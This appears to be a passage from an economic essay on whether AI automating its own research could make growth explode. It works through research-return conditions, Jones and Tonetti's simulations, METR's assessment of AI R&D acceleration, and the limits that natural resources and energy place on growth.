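Counting computing power as a research input can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that in one year the number of researchers doubles, their computing power quadruples and software becomes three times as efficient. Tripling is about 1.58 doublings, so counting only researchers gives a return of 1.58. But research effort in Greenblatt's model has risen by 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45 doublings, which gives a return of only 1.09. If computing power then stopped growing, AI could add only to the labour part, and the relevant return would be 0.55 × 1.09, or 0.60, which is below 1, so progress would slow.

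Better software may also make experiments cheaper, which would bring the figure back towards 1.09. That helps less if researchers need to test their ideas on the largest models, because those keep getting larger.

Tadepalli's own growth model tracks which research tasks AI can do, and it assumes that extra researchers cannot substitute for better ones. In this model, a software explosion must meet two conditions rather than one.

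A feedback loop alone is not enough to make growth accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. But Bloom and colleagues found that chip research had become less productive over time.

### When computing power also grows

AI companies are adding chips quickly, and more chips can run more AI researchers even if the software stays the same. If computing power grows at the rate gC and the return to research, r, is below one, efficiency settles at a growth rate of

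gA = r·gC/(1−r)

Measured in doublings per year, software efficiency would improve as fast as computing power grows if the return were 0.5, and four times as fast if it were 0.8. Growing computing power therefore keeps progress from fading, but only while companies can keep increasing it at the same rate. With a return above one, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips, and extra chips make the acceleration happen sooner.

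The condition becomes easier to meet if AI also raises output elsewhere, because a richer economy can pay for more research. Let A now be know-how in the whole economy, and suppose that society spends a constant fraction of its output on research. In the long run, a 1 percent rise in A raises output by 1/(1−α) percent, where α is capital's exponent in the production function. Research effort rises by the same percentage, so growth accelerates if

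λ/(1−φ) > 1−α

With a return to research of 0.32, growth would accelerate only if α, capital's exponent, were greater than 0.68. It is currently between 0.3 and 0.4. If machines could do everything that workers do, however, labour's exponent would be added to capital's, and α would be close to one.

### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made this argument in a 2023 paper, which the Foundation for American Innovation summarises. They define explosive growth as 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. Using the 0.32 estimate, they find that α can be as low as 0.68. They conclude that explosive growth is hard to avoid in models with full automation.

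In a review, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research alone might not. The same condition explains this result. If AI did all research but people still did most other work, α would stay near 0.3, and a return of 0.32 would be too small to meet the condition.

Partial automation of many fields could be enough to make growth accelerate if the fields help one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the feedback loop through output with one between different kinds of research. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which would then run more software research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of other sectors lead to infinite growth within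 six years.

The simulation, which its creators describe as simple, starts from full automation of software research. The strength of the combined feedback loops is unknown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition with economic feedback as a task for future research.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) get explosive growth from data instead of research. When a firm does a task, it produces data that developers can use to train machines for that task and similar ones. Better machines produce more, which generates more data. Because data does not wear out, growth in their model becomes infinite in finite time once people also invest in more machines. This happens even if tasks are strong complements and each addition to the data helps much less than the one before.

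Without that investment, automation in the model takes a long time to finish because the share of tasks that people do declines as a power law. If the share fell in proportion to 1 divided by the number of years, for example, it would drop from 10 percent after ten years to 1 percent only after a century. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people would still do them more cheaply. Farboodi and colleagues also find that automation can advance quickly in a few industries that generate useful data for one another, while most of the economy still depends on human labour.

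The Foundation doubts that we can learn much about the real economy from such models. They depend on the return to research staying at 0.32 however many AI researchers there are, and the Foundation expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. This concern is reasonable because the estimate comes from a period when research effort grew by a few percent a year rather than a thousandfold.

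The Foundation also argues that production would outrun consumption if the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines. This is less convincing as a limit on growth, because statisticians count a new power station as output just as they count a restaurant meal. However, an economy that mostly built power stations and data centres would do little for living standards until people consumed more.

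### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti extended their task model to cover research and simulated two futures. In one, AI continues the pattern of automation in American private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
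|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Remaining tasks automated at the start, percent a year | 1.7 | 4 |
| Growth at the start, percent a year | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Later growth, percent a year | 2.5 by 2075 | Nearly 10 by 2040 |
| Long-run result | 19 percent a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

Growth accelerates in both cases because automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI follows past patterns, the acceleration is hard to notice, with income per person in 2060 only 13 percent higher than with constant growth.

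The gap between the two futures comes from the strength of the feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

Φ = [λ/(1−φ)] · [θL + θK·sK/(1−sK)]

The first bracket is the return to research, which they set at one-third. In the second, θL and θK are the percentages by which people and machines get better at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. Capital's share of income, sK, settles a little above 36 percent, so sK/(1−sK) is about 0.57. This ratio appears because machines are used to make both goods and more machines.

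Jones and Tonetti set θL at 0.5 in both simulations, but θK is 4.13 in one and 9.96 in the other. The results are

Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) = 0.95

Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 9.96) = 2.06

If Φ is above one, growth accelerates without limit, even with a constant population. If Φ is below one, growth approaches Φ·n/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. For example, if Φ is 0.95 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, growth approaches 19 percent a year.

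That long-run figure is very sensitive to Φ. A Φ of 0.90 would give growth of 9 percent a year, and with a Φ of 1 growth would have no limit. Jones and Tonetti show that Φ depends mainly on how quickly firms are automating tasks at the start, a rate they asked ChatGPT to estimate. By their approximate formula, halving this automation rate of 1.7 percent would reduce Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to about 1.3 percent.

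The forecast of 2.5 percent by 2075 depends much less on how far automation eventually goes. Jones and Tonetti also simulated one future in which people must always do 3 percent of tasks and another in which machines eventually do them all. Growth is almost the same in all of these simulations for the first 75 years. After that, it explodes if machines take over every task, but falls towards 0.5 percent a year if some tasks always need people, because output can grow no faster than people improve at those tasks.

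Weak links are also why even a Φ of 2 takes about 40 years to produce an explosion in growth. Jones concludes that growth would accelerate greatly only if the vast majority of these weak links were automated.

The faster simulation already looks wrong about the 2020s. Its growth rate starts at 4.2 percent a year and passes 6 percent by 2030, but American output per hour grew by only 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025. The simulation is more useful for illustrating what rapid automation could do than for predicting growth in particular years.

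### Critics who expect faster automation

Several critics think both simulations automate work too slowly. If 4 percent of the remaining tasks were automated each year, people would still be doing about half of their 2023 tasks in 2040. The rate rises over time in the simulation, but the tasks left to people remain a constraint for decades.

Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030. On that view, the elasticity of substitution between human tasks and machine tasks would soon stop mattering, because the tasks that limit output would no longer depend on humans. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario from a newer version of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

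Jones and Tonetti suggest that some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom, may need people for several decades. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these jobs that growth requires. The argument is that AI has progressed rapidly at software and other cognitive tasks, and that physical tasks will follow the same trend. The claim about physical tasks is the weakest part, because a software agent can practise on thousands of computers at once, while a robot has to be built, maintained and kept from breaking things.

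Coey objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so a discovery about AI has the same effect as a discovery about anything else, and AI cannot improve itself faster than the rest of the economy improves. Coey suggests adding digital workers that would grow in number with investment in AI and could take over tasks where human labour is scarce. AI might also change the idea production function by helping scientists combine earlier work (a higher φ) or avoid wasted effort (a higher λ).

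Small changes in φ would matter. With λ at 1, raising φ from −2 to −1 increases the return to research from one-third to one-half. If nothing else changed, this would raise Φ in the slower simulation from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Long-run data cannot yet show whether AI has changed φ, so Jones and Tonetti's choice is defensible. However, it excludes by assumption much of what the critics expect.

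### What AI has done for AI research

The best evidence on AI's effect on research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

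Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the test scores. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

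Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, which would account for some of the speed-up. In Greenblatt's model, doubling researchers' effective output makes software progress 46 percent faster if computing power stays the same, and twice as fast if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the speed-up is below 50 percent, though this relies on an assumption about how much computing power Anthropic added.

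A doubling of researchers' output is plausible. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled how much a researcher there gets done, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with these assumptions.

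Faster progress can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress for a while even if people did all the research behind it. When Anthropic's Mythos model scored unusually well earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the result could be a fluke or due to an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's later findings make both explanations less likely.

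Even a true doubling of the pace would not show that the return to research is above one. Adding AI researchers speeds up progress at first whether or not the return is above one, just as both columns of the earlier table begin with the same first year. The difference appears only in later rounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

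### Mathematical proofs and economic output

AI's results in mathematics have been more dramatic. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude (Understanding AI 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A month earlier, OpenAI had posted solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported. Its model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent.

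These results show that AI can produce new ideas of the highest quality as well as help people write code. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because it requires no experiments and a computer can check many of the proofs. Drug research would still need clinical trials even if AI could suggest a promising drug every minute.

A major discovery may also add very little to output. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens an AI-generated proof that overturned a basic assumption in computer science about how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The number of steps had grown with the square of the list's length, and the new method lowered that exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, this saves about 1.6 percent of the steps, not counting the extra work that a more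 complicated method usually involves.

### Forecasts of acceleration

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little AI progress, except the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

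This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow progress in AI, including those based on data that end in 2023. It is weaker evidence about economic growth. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, also underestimated AI companies' revenue, but the combined annual rate that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July, $100 billion by Todd's count, is less than 0.1 percent of world output.

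Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research is close to fully automated by the end of the year. Erdil expects automation to take longer. In a November 2026 debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

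Erdil's 2023 paper with Besiroglu is one of the best-known arguments for explosive growth, but someone can believe that full automation would make growth explode and still think full automation is more than a decade away. Todd's extrapolation is about research inside one company, while full automation includes the work of electricians and nurses. If Erdil and Todd are both right, AI research could speed up enormously for years before economic growth does.

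### Where natural resources would limit growth again

Full automation would remove human labour as a constraint, but not land, energy or minerals. If machines did all the work, the exponents on capital and natural resources would add up to one, so 1−α would equal β, the resource exponent. The condition for acceleration would then be

λ/(1−φ) > β

Natural capital earns about 5 percent of income in developed countries. A return to research of 0.32 is well above that share, so on current figures natural resources would not prevent growth from accelerating.

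But the resource share would probably not stay at 5 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and everything else is 0.5, the resource share passes 32 percent once capital has grown about ninefold relative to resources. Growth would then stop accelerating, unless new knowledge allowed more to be produced from the same resources. An economy growing by 30 percent a year, with capital growing at the same rate and resource use constant, would reach that point in less than nine years.

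Knowledge has often let people get more from resources, as it did with American copper and shale oil. AI might help geologists find ore or engineers design better solar panels. But companies would still need time to dig mines and build power stations, unless robots could speed up that work too.

Energy is the constraint that critics of slow forecasts take most seriously. Bayesian Investor expects the main limits on growth after 2030 to resemble energy shortages more than labour shortages. If running every AI chip sold so far takes about 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and that amount doubled every year, in less than nine years AI would need as much electricity as the world uses today.

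Waste heat would also become a problem much sooner. Naudé's warning that the Earth's surface would boil in about 400 years assumed that energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year. At 30 percent a year, energy use would rise by the same factor in about 35 years. Output could grow faster than energy use, but it would have to grow far faster for explosive growth to last even a few decades.

Long before then, scarcity would change who benefits from growth. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall after full automation, depending partly on how important natural resources are. If machines were cheap to copy but land and energy were scarce, a growing share of income would go to the owners of land and energy as resource rent.
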